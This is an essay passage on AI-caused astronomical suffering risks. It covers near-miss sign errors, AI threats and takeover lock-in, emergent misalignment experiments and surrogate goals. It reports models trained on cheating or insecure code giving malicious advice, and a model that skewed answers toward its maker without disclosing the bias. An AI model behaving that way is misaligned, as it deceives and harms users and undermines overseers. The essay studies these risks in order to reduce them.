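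The search for efficiency can also end suffering. In a 2017 essay that Sotala and Gloor discuss, Ben West argued that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells could replace factory farms if it became cheaper. Future projects might likewise use tools that feel nothing, because those tools work better. West acknowledged that efficiency could also lead to new suffering, so his examples don't settle whether it will reduce or increase suffering in future. They suggest that factory farming, though one of the worst precedents, is only one of several.

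### Suffering caused on purpose

Few people want others to suffer for its own sake, but those who do may be unusually good at gaining power. DiGiovanni reports that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). A dictator with these traits who used AI to make their rule permanent could cause suffering indefinitely. Past dictators eventually died, and they depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. Obedient AI systems could replace those soldiers and officials, and life-extension technology might keep the dictator alive.

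Cruelty could also persist without a dictator. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the first superintelligent AI gives every living human a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. Among billions of owners, some would almost certainly abuse the beings in their territory. Even a tiny minority of cruel owners could cause astronomical suffering, although most of the universe might be pleasant.

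The wish to punish is much more common than sadism. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires, and hostility between groups can strengthen this belief. DiGiovanni thinks such attitudes are relatively likely to persist unless people argue against them, because they recur throughout history. An AI that enforced them could punish far more widely and for far longer than any human court.

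Threats could cause suffering even if nobody values suffering. Suppose one AI wants resources controlled by a second AI that cares about preventing suffering. The first could threaten to create suffering minds unless the second hands over the resources. If the second believes the threat and yields, no one suffers. But it might refuse, either because it suspects a bluff or because it wants to discourage later threats. The first might then carry out the threat so that others take its future threats seriously.

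Both AIs would have done better to make a deal, so each has a reason to avoid this outcome. But DiGiovanni argues that the known causes of war between rational humans could still apply to them. For example, rivals may misjudge each other's strength or be unable to make binding promises. Nobody knows whether advanced AIs would be better than governments at solving these problems. A threat of this kind works only against someone who cares about suffering, so an AI's compassion could give its rivals a reason to create victims.

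An AI might also acquire hostile motives of its own. Evolution favoured vengefulness in some circumstances, since a reputation for retaliating can deter attacks, and DiGiovanni suggests that some training methods might favour it too. A model trained on human writing could also imitate human vengefulness. He cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed such tendencies in 2023. Its hostile messages are evidence that a model can imitate vengefulness, but they don't show that the chatbot had a lasting wish to harm anyone.

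### Near misses

An AI that is indifferent to suffering may pose less risk of causing it on a vast scale than one that cares about feelings but values them wrongly. Most goals an AI could have don't concern suffering. An AI that only aimed to make paperclips might cause suffering as a by-product, but it would have no reason to make that suffering worse. An AI that came close to sharing human values would care about what minds feel, and a mistake in how it valued those feelings could lead it to put all its effort into producing suffering.

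In an essay on near misses for Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives two deliberately simple examples. In the first, an AI is meant to maximise V, a perfect mathematical description of human values, but an error reverses the sign and it maximises −V instead. The more accurately people had described their values, the worse the result would be. In the second, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it has a slightly wrong idea of happiness and creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. Tomasik thinks this future would contain far less suffering than the first, because the AI isn't trying to produce any.

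The first example matters because there may be much more room to increase suffering than to reduce it. Suppose a future run by an indifferent AI would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that cared about suffering could prevent at most that millionth, whereas one with the sign reversed could produce nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal were greater than one in a million, giving an AI concern for suffering would increase expected suffering.

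This result depends on both invented figures. If the reversed AI could produce only a thousandth of the possible suffering, a reversal would need a probability above one in a thousand to outweigh the benefit. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether concern for suffering does harm overall. He thinks such concern is quite positive among people who study these problems, but he is less sure about trying to write it into an AI.

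An AI that valued only happiness would not pose the same danger if its goal were reversed. Most futures contain little of the happiness that is physically possible, so minimising happiness would destroy comparatively little. But a classical utilitarian AI also values the absence of suffering, so reversing its goal would make it produce suffering.

Sign errors do happen. DiGiovanni describes a case that Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in 2019, when OpenAI was training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly. A bug made the model maximise that text instead. The stakes were low because the model only wrote text. The case shows that capable developers can miss such a mistake, but it doesn't show how often one would get past the checks on a far more powerful system. Those checks could include having independent teams specify the goal, or testing the system before giving it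 any power.

Tomasik's other example comes from Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An IT worker who was asked about a fraudulent email called it "legitimate" when he meant to write "illegitimate". This nearly correct answer helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, while a correct or meaningless one would have done no harm.

More realistic errors would probably involve judgements about values rather than a single sign. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that learns what to value from human history. Some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it caused improper dreams, which they thought were more important to prevent than pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these could build a world recognisably based on human ideals but full of avoidable suffering.

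More work on alignment could raise the risk of a near miss, which complicates the usual hope that such work makes AI safer. In Tomasik's model, the risk is close to zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, zero if the attempt succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. Whether better alignment would raise or lower the risk therefore depends on where the field now stands, which nobody knows.

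Even so, Tomasik doubts that near misses cause more suffering overall than other outcomes. An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness might still recognise that the worst agony is bad and avoid it, while a paperclip maximiser would be indifferent to it. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and so create few sentient beings. He thinks reversed goals, even if very unlikely, might be bad enough to make near misses the greater danger, but says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

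### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained further on a narrow task, such as writing computer code with security flaws, also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment, and researchers have since reproduced it with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 per cent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty, using a direction they had found in the original model, and the share fell to between 21 and 24 per cent.

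It is unclear how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and it was more severe in larger models. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the performance on that task. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

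These experiments support one claim behind the concern about hostile AI, that training can produce broadly harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. They also give some support to the idea that a well-behaved model can be close to a badly behaved one, since a small amount of extra training turned one into the other. But giving malicious answers falls far short of having a stable plan to create suffering, and developers can detect such failures with ordinary tests. Neither these experiments nor the 2019 sign error shows that any AI suffers.

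### Whether artificial minds could suffer

Several of the mechanisms require machines that can feel. This is possible only if consciousness doesn't depend on living matter, which many philosophers and scientists dispute. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence from different theories of consciousness and finds that it counts against consciousness in present language models, though not decisively, and strongly favours consciousness in chickens. The evidence for consciousness is therefore much stronger for factory-farmed animals than for any existing AI.

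Consciousness may not be enough for suffering either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposal that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and cannot recognise its self-model as a model. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, they would eliminate artificial suffering, though future agents might not bother to do so.

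People could also create suffering minds without noticing. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) compares four futures according to whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. It ranks as worst the future in which AI is conscious but society believes it isn't, because people would then have no reason to protect it. The opposite mistake ranks second, since people might sacrifice the interests of humans and animals for machines that feel nothing.

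The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare (how well or badly things can go for them). The median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate for one being created by 2030 was 20 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

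The median for 2040 was about 50 per cent among both AI specialists and digital minds researchers, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

They recommend comparing their results with a larger and more representative survey by Noemi Dreksler and colleagues. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that the 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public in that survey gave median estimates of 25 to 30 per cent for the chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2034. People recruited through two consciousness conferences were more cautious. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 6 per cent of the 247 respondents said that some current AI systems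 are conscious, and 39 per cent said that some future ones will be. The question had no "don't know" option.

Caviola and Saad also asked what would happen after the first digital mind, assuming it was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that within five years, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Participants disagreed about whether the digital minds' welfare would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. Optimists expected people to design minds for well-being, or the minds to improve themselves. Pessimists pointed to neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

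A billion human-sized digital minds would matter enormously, but they would be fewer than the people now alive. Even if all of them suffered, their number would have to grow by several orders of magnitude before Baumann called it an s-risk. The survey therefore makes large numbers of digital minds more plausible, but it gives no estimate of the probability of astronomical suffering.

### Why the worst cases may be very improbable

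Suffering would be greatest if a powerful agent deliberately maximised it, but hardly anyone has that goal. A sadistic ruler would have to defeat everyone who wants something else. Threats between AIs would probably cause less than the maximum, because carrying them out uses resources. An AI whose goal was reversed by mistake could cause the maximum, but only if the error went undetected in every test and the AI then gained control of a large part of the universe.

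Suffering as a by-product is easier to imagine, but each scenario assumes that a mind with feelings would do the work best. Human workers feel pain because they inherited it from their animal ancestors. An engineer who wanted a robot to avoid damage could use a warning signal that nobody experiences, as a smoke alarm detects danger without fear. If consciousness uses extra energy or makes behaviour less predictable, competition would remove it. But if it comes automatically with intelligence, as some of Caviola and Saad's participants suggested, every capable worker might be able to suffer.

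Writers on the subject rarely put a number on the total risk. According to Rozas (2023), in *Review of the book*, Baumann assigns suffering risks (s-risks) a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. This estimate comes from personal judgement, not from a model or survey. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks about as probable as extinction, while DiGiovanni says the worst ones seem much less likely. They may disagree less than it appears, because Sotala and Gloor include futures in which only a small fraction of a vast population suffers.

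Any such number depends heavily on how s-risks are defined. Rozas finds Baumann's definition too restrictive and would count any possible future with a substantial amount of suffering. By that standard, the growth of factory farming was an s-risk that came true, and another disaster of that size would hardly be surprising. Rozas also objects that a definition based on total suffering could count a galaxy full of wonderful lives as an s-risk if everyone in it felt mild discomfort for a few minutes. A high probability of s-risks in one of these broad senses is little evidence that widespread agony is likely.

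A rough estimate of the chance of vast suffering among digital minds can start from the experts' 73 per cent chance that someone creates such minds. Three more things then have to happen: the minds become astronomically numerous, many of them suffer severely, and nobody with enough power prevents it. If each has a 20 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the overall probability is about 1 in 170. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it is about 1 in 11,000. These 20 and 5 per cent figures are assumptions. The 73 per cent comes from a survey, but its respondents were probably more inclined to expect digital minds than most experts are.

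## Whether anyone can now influence what future AI systems value

However likely astronomical suffering is, preventing it can be a priority only if people can affect it now. Most of the scenarios take place after AI systems have become far more capable than humans, when people may have little influence over events. Anyone who wants to prevent them therefore has to act beforehand and have good reason to expect the effects to last.

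### Looking past the arrival of powerful AI

Researchers trying to prevent extinction have to forecast events up to the point at which AI becomes powerful. They have to judge whether a system will try to take control and what would stop it, but if they succeed, people survive to deal with whatever comes next. Researchers trying to prevent s-risks also have to forecast what happens afterwards, and feedback will come too late for them to correct a wrong guess. They have to predict what minds the AIs will create, how the AIs will treat their rivals, and whether a safeguard built today will still affect them.

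Baumann adds that later decisions can undo most of what people do now, and that a large future would dilute anyone's influence. If a trillion people had an equal say in how the future goes, each would control a trillionth of an outcome that affects a trillion people, so the numbers would cancel out. But he thinks the present generation may have more influence than that, because it can affect later generations, which can't affect it.

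The main answer to both problems is lock-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 1 per cent chance that later events wipe out the effect of a reform. The chance that the effect lasts a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. But if an AI takes control after 30 years and keeps its goals from then on, the effect has a 74 per cent chance of lasting that long, and any influence it then has on the AI's goals becomes permanent. Even if such a takeover had only a 10 per cent chance, the chance of lasting influence would be about 7 per cent.

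An AI agent that keeps its goals will pursue them even in circumstances nobody foresaw, so people who shape the goals of the first powerful agents don't have to predict them all. DiGiovanni sets two conditions for this kind of influence: the outcome must depend on what people do in the near term, and the change must last. Today's language models meet the first condition better than the second. Experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a little extra training can change a model's behaviour on many subjects, so the next round of training might also undo a good change.

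If lock-in is still far away, people could instead leave later generations better prepared. DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against taking risks of immense suffering. Baumann suggests saving money until better opportunities arise, or trying to improve civilisation over the next century or two. These approaches depend on later generations keeping enough power to use what they inherit.

### Keeping an AI's goals far from the worst ones

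To guard against near misses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed designing an AI so that no small error could turn it into one that maximises suffering. He called this separation from hyperexistential risk, the risk of outcomes worse than extinction. For instance, an AI built only to design better batteries needs no detailed description of what makes a mind miserable, so a reversed sign in its goal would produce bad batteries. However, such an AI would also have no reason to protect anyone from suffering.

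A different design gives the AI a "surrogate goal" as a decoy for threats. For example, an AI could count each tortured mind as a loss of 100 units and each platinum cube of a certain size as a loss of 101. A rival that wanted to blackmail it would do slightly better by threatening to make cubes, and a rival that carried out the threat would make platinum cubes instead of torturing minds. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann wrote the first public post about them in 2017, and Yudkowsky considered a similar idea independently.

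The decoy could also help with sign errors. If an error reversed the AI's whole goal, the goal would rank cubes slightly above tortured minds, and the AI would make cubes if they took no more resources to produce. But if the error reversed only the part of the goal that concerns minds, the decoy would not help. The design also assumes that developers can give an AI a precise goal and check that the AI has it, which is hard with a language model.

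### Training out spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk has done most of its recent experiments on a broader means of influence, the character traits that language models pick up in training. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* says that the Center worries mainly about AIs that create suffering deliberately, and singles out spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. If an AI is going to be misaligned, the Center would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious. The Center says that no specific path to catastrophe stands out, so it looks for findings that would be useful in many scenarios.

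Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk helped discover emergent misalignment, and the center lists a 2026 paper in *Nature* that found misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases for some models. Even mild training data can cause the problem. In one experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on over a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poems that exploit a flaw in the scoring. The model then encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another, Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the same model only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time. Developers therefore can't prevent the effect just by removing harmful material from the training data.

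The Center's main remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it when the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, training does less to make it a general habit. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. A model trained with an added instruction to speak Spanish learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The same method reduced emergent misalignment.

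Later studies found weaknesses in the method. Prompts that resemble the training instruction can still bring the unwanted trait back. Across seven set-ups, the Center's researchers found that models sometimes tie whatever they learn to the exact wording of the training prompt, which can make the method look more effective than it is. When they varied the wording, the desired traits carried over better, but so did the unwanted ones. A 2026 version mixes in examples known to be safe, under ordinary prompts. When a 5 per cent pool of these examples was repeated until it made up a quarter of the training, the unwanted trait appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data. Another version, tested in nine set-ups on five families of models, seemed to improve on earlier methods, but the margins of error were too wide to say by how much.

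Other developers are working on the same problem. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes how to find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and use it to prevent the trait from emerging in training. The company demonstrated this on two small open models.

These results make it credible that developers can influence a model's character. They are weaker evidence about spite, since most of the experiments measured misalignment in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions a more direct test of whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. The Center had not yet published the results. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the Center only recently decided to concentrate on malevolent personas.

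A model's values are also hard to detect. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper with a contributor from the Center, describes a test in which a user who is considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose that the choice of company had influenced its answer. A preference for one's maker is far from sadism, but if ordinary use doesn't reveal that preference, it might not reveal sadism either.

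### Making conflict between AIs less destructive

Even AIs without spite could cause suffering by carrying out threats or fighting. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, DiGiovanni gives an example of how two rational AIs might end up in a war neither wants. Each binds a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before it can see that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down.

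A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, the two AIs might agree to make the same demands as before but to settle any deadlock by simulating a war and accepting its result. They wouldn't need to agree on what division is fair, and neither would become easier to exploit. Since detailed simulations could contain suffering minds, the AIs would have to keep the simulated war simple.

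It is harder to show that each AI would want to take part. If a simulated war does less damage than a real one, an AI might raise its demand from 60 to 70 per cent, and a rival that expected this would refuse the scheme. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study when agents would adopt such schemes. Under their conditions, each party does at least as well as if it had given in. In the example, giving in to a demand for 60 per cent leaves 40, so each AI would get at least 40 per cent, even if a real war would have left both with 10.

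The result assumes, among other things, that the AIs commit independently and can verify how a rival would have responded to different commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) considers a less demanding kind of verification, in which players make promises and others can tell when a promise is broken by watching the game.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. The Center's work is mainly meant to stop people from accidentally ruling them out. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval as a precaution. If a war then killed all humans, the AI couldn't get approval to adopt a surrogate goal.

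In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop on what to ask of AI companies, and it has since begun testing whether current models unwisely make commitments that rule out these methods. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* describes what would count as a clear failure. DiGiovanni says it is unclear how well evidence from today's models will apply to later ones. The Center also reports that very limited capacity is holding the work back.

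### Who controls AI, and whom they care about

Other measures aim to keep sadistic or ruthless people from gaining control of advanced AI. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies improve their security against hackers and strengthen their internal checks and balances. More stable democracies would also help. None of these measures requires identifying dangerous individuals.

Identifying highly malevolent people would be difficult. *What is malevolence* notes that malevolent traits lie on a continuum and can coexist with moral convictions, so people often fail to recognise them. Because highly malevolent people are rare, even a good test would flag mostly people who are not. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidates for powerful jobs are highly malevolent, and that a test catches eight of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag about 58 people, of whom only 14 per cent would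 be highly malevolent. A positive result might justify looking more closely at a candidate, but not barring them from the job.

People could also try to widen moral concern, so that whoever holds power cares about animals and digital minds. This might prevent suffering that arises from indifference, whatever its exact cause. In *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Baumann recommends spreading better values and improving politics, partly because he thinks nobody has probably thought of most s-risks.

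But DiGiovanni warns that people who value digital minds or wild animals may want to create more of them, some of which would have miserable lives. Wider concern could also make near misses worse, since an AI trained to care about more kinds of being could harm more kinds if the training went wrong. Human values will affect the distant future only if humans, or AIs that share those values, stay in control.

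### When alignment could increase suffering

Alignment research is by far the best-known way to influence what AI systems value, but its effect on suffering could go in either direction. Suppose that an indifferent AI would cause 1 unit of suffering, an aligned one 0.1 and a near miss x. A research programme takes 10 percentage points of probability away from the indifferent AI, adding 9 to the aligned one and 1 to the near miss. Expected suffering then changes by

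0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01x − 0.10 × 1 = 0.01x − 0.091.

It rises if x is greater than 9.1. In other words, alignment research would increase expected suffering if a near miss were more than about nine times as bad as an indifferent AI. This threshold depends heavily on the other invented numbers:

| Suffering in an aligned future | Points that go to near misses, out of 10 | Expected suffering rises if x is above |
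|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 1.2 | 1 | any value |

In the last row, humans with obedient AI cause more suffering than an indifferent AI would, so alignment increases expected suffering even without near misses. DiGiovanni thinks this is possible because people might spread sentient life without preventing its suffering, or a malevolent ruler might use aligned AI. He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks.

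The calculation assumes that alignment research creates near misses without fixing any. If the same programme also moved 2 percentage points of probability from near misses to aligned AI, the probability of a near miss would fall by 1 point overall, and expected suffering would fall for every positive value of x. AI companies will try to align their systems regardless of what people worried about s-risks do, so some near misses may happen anyway. Extra research might then mostly correct errors in systems already close to human values.

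Combining alignment with safeguards could also change the result. If x is 20, the original programme raises expected suffering by 0.109. If a safeguard that separates the AI's goals from the worst ones cut x to 5, the combination would lower it by 0.041. This gives people who want both survival and less suffering a reason to work on alignment and safeguards together, provided the safeguard works.

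### Cluelessness and unawareness

Nobody knows the real numbers in the table. Philosophers call this kind of problem cluelessness, which means being unable to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds. An example of the first is driving to the shops, which may affect who meets whom and so who is born centuries later. There is no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. The second kind is harder because there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them, as with alignment's effect on suffering.

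DiGiovanni's introduction to reducing s-risks answers this problem by pointing to lock-in. He has since developed an objection that threatens his own answer. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), part of a longer series, he argues that we haven't even thought of many of the possible futures that matter, and can describe the others only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures that differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument in three premises:

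1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would find its expected value higher.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to think that the ideal version would rank one action above the other or rank them equally.
3. Our understanding of any action's total consequences is that coarse.

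Impartial concern for everyone therefore doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. In the alignment example, if all we can say is that x lies between 2 and 100, the research programme could lower expected suffering by 0.071 or raise it by 0.909. DiGiovanni would call picking a number in the middle arbitrary, because the evidence doesn't favour it over many others. On his view, an action's expected value is a range, and we should suspend judgement between two actions unless one is better on every reasonable way of filling in the details.

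One reply is that consequences we haven't thought of are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make the two directions equally likely, and that discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of the rest. For example, someone who had never heard of near misses might have assumed that alignment's unknown effects on suffering cancelled out, and learning about them would have given that person reason to doubt this.

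Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that ordinary decisions also have unforeseeable consequences, yet we aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary life we understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success. A doctor prescribing a drug can rely on results from earlier patients, whereas nobody has a record of successfully steering civilisations. Gregory Lewis suggested that our judgements may still be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to choose between actions. DiGiovanni doubts that they are, because the ideas that occur to us may reflect what we find interesting rather than what is true.

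DiGiovanni's replies are stronger against confident estimates than against tentative ones. Choosing the width of the range is itself a judgement, and a wide enough range makes almost any two actions impossible to compare. Someone who thinks x is probably below 9 could admit that the guess is weak and still see no better basis for a choice. DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about the first premise and about whether we should always go with a best guess, and he has invited further criticism of both.

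He also says that cluelessness wouldn't make everything pointless, because honesty, compassion and other values could still guide people. He continues to lead the Center's work on conflict between AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research programme on "strategic readiness", which studies when an intervention is likely to reduce s-risks and how it might backfire. Much of that research is not public.

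### Whether extinction work escapes the objection

The argument from unawareness applies to anyone who justifies an action by its total consequences. DiGiovanni illustrates it with an effort to reduce existential risk from AI. Work to prevent extinction requires fewer predictions, but anyone who calls it good on longtermist grounds still has to claim that a future with humanity is better than one without it. That claim depends on the same unknowns about digital minds, space settlement and conflict. A suffering-focused person might be as unsure about the value of survival as about the value of alignment.

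But extinction work can also be justified without any claim about the distant future, because it could save the lives of everyone now alive. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its 2025 research, Sylvester Kollin, DiGiovanni and two colleagues explore setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They argue that this favours helping people in the near term over longtermism. The main objection they consider is that the method can rank options in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

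If we bracket in this way, much of the case for preventing extinction remains, but we set aside nearly all the beings that s-risk work was meant to help. Some of that work would still have near-term benefits. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* says that preventing malicious personas likely reduces both extinction risk and s-risks, and AIs that negotiate better could prevent wars this century. But we would then have to compare s-risk work with other ways of protecting people alive now, without counting the astronomical number of future beings it might help. Unawareness therefore weakens the longtermist case for both priorities, but it leaves more reason to work on preventing extinction.

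### What would show progress

Nobody can observe whether a project has prevented suffering thousands of years from now, but researchers can test the earlier steps its success would depend on. For traits, the most informative test would be whether an improvement survives later training. Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one to avoid spite, and then put both through the same long course of competitive tasks. Suppose the untreated copy then accepted a loss to hurt its opponent in 20 per cent of new situations, and the treated copy did so in 5 per cent. If the gap held in larger models and in situations unlike any in training, it would be good evidence that developers can influence this trait in a lasting way. If further training closed the gap, there would be much less reason to hope that developers can shape later systems through today's models. *Concrete research ideas on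 AI personas* calls the relevant property persona stability, meaning that a model keeps the same tendencies in unfamiliar contexts.

For conflict, it would be a good sign if AI agents adopted safe Pareto improvements without prompting and lost less when negotiations failed, without demanding more. AI companies would also have to use the methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* acknowledges that many promising technical measures depend on those companies and on others working on AI safety.

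None of these results would answer the argument from unawareness, because an intervention could pass every test and still backfire in a way nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni suggests studying that problem separately, by comparing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often people have discovered decisive new considerations. If some methods remained accurate in the fields where such discoveries were most frequent, there would be more reason to trust their forecasts about a world run by AI.

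## Whether the concern depends on the extinction argument or stands on its own

Describing s-risks as a further stop on a train suggests that people come to worry about them by first accepting the argument about extinction. The concern could depend on that argument in how people came to it, in what the case for it assumes, or in the practical work, and the answer is different for each.

### How the first people came to it

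Tomasik's interest began with ordinary social causes, and 80,000 Hours' *Interview with Brian Tomasik* doesn't mention extinction. In it, he recalls a speech in 2000 by the activist Ralph Nader about injustice and what young people could do about it. Five years later, the philosopher Peter Singer's writing persuaded him that animals can suffer.

Tomasik's *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* recounts that he had been president of his high school's environmental club and at first assumed that preserving wild habitats was good for animals. In July 2005 he read that insects might be sentient, and the spider webs in his basement began to look horrible to him. By October he was asking Singer in a letter whether a utilitarian should support destroying the rainforest if insects' lives were bad on balance. So he was asking whether a vast population's existence is good six years before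 he asked the same question about space. He met Gloor in a Facebook group on wild-animal suffering that a friend had revived in 2012, and he helped start the Foundational Research Institute in 2013.

Tomasik's moral concern came from thinking about animals, but the debate about humanity's future also influenced what he wrote. A question from Rob Wiblin, who later interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, prompted his 2011 essay on space colonisation. Part of his picture of the future came from Bostrom, a writer known for his work on extinction. The essay opens with a scenario from Bostrom in which competition replaces human values such as fun and relationships with whatever spreads best.

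Other people worried about extinction first. In a comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), Ben Millwood says that he did, and that he found other dangers as he thought through the details. He had assumed that the wider community took the same path, but isn't sure that it did.

Gloor has said that he and his colleagues began their research with a class of outcomes that would be "overridingly bad" on his values, then asked whether such outcomes might happen and looked for the most likely and most severe. People who want to do good usually start with a problem and ask how to fix it. His group didn't choose s-risks for being especially probable or easy to prevent.

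He says this way of working is prone to two biases. One is the winner's curse. Suppose 20 scenarios are equally dangerous, but researchers overestimate some and underestimate others by chance. The scenario that looks worst will probably be one they have overestimated. The other is confirmation bias. People who look for reasons why something might happen may come to think it more likely than it is. Both are reasons to trust estimates of particular scenarios less, but not reasons to think the underlying values are mistaken. Someone who starts from Bostrom's 10³⁸ possible lives and then looks for ways they could be lost could make the same errors.

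### What each moral view implies

Sittler (2018) lists reducing extinction risk and reducing severe future suffering among a cluster of related views about the long-term future. Treating them as related views fits the logic better than treating them as successive steps, because the two priorities don't always rest on the same values. The table compares five views, considering only how well lives go and leaving out duties such as respecting other people's wish for humanity to continue.

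| View | Is extinction a top concern? | Are s-risks a top concern? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | Yes, if the future would be mostly happy | Only if the future looks bleak or s-risk work achieves much more | Forecasts, and what work can achieve |
| High exchange rate | Only if happiness would far exceed suffering and s-risk work achieves little | Usually | How the rate compares with the break-even point |
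| Procreation asymmetry | Yes, as the death of everyone alive, but not as the loss of future lives | Yes, if people can reduce them | Whether failing to create happy lives is a loss |
| Care only for people who exist anyway | Yes, alongside other causes of early death | Only if those people could be victims | How soon the danger comes |
| Lexical priority for extreme suffering | Only through its effect on extreme suffering | Yes, if people can reduce them | Whether any happiness can outweigh such suffering |

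Someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority can put s-risks first without thinking that extinction would be a great loss. The procreation asymmetry also supports this priority without Bostrom's claim that future happy lives make extinction so bad. Concern about s-risks therefore stands on its own for people with these views. A classical utilitarian's concern is more like an extension of the extinction argument, since they would add up future happiness and suffering as Bostrom does and change only the forecast.

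Rejecting the priority of preventing extinction doesn't by itself lead to a concern with s-risks. *Existential risk as common cause* gives the example of a deep ecologist who thinks the world would be better off without people but wants other species to survive. This person would still have to oppose a catastrophe that ended all life.

### The premise about lasting effects

Both longtermist arguments require present actions to have lasting effects, even where their values differ. Hutchinson suspects that preventing extinction meets this condition much better than other work, whose effects mostly fade within years or centuries.

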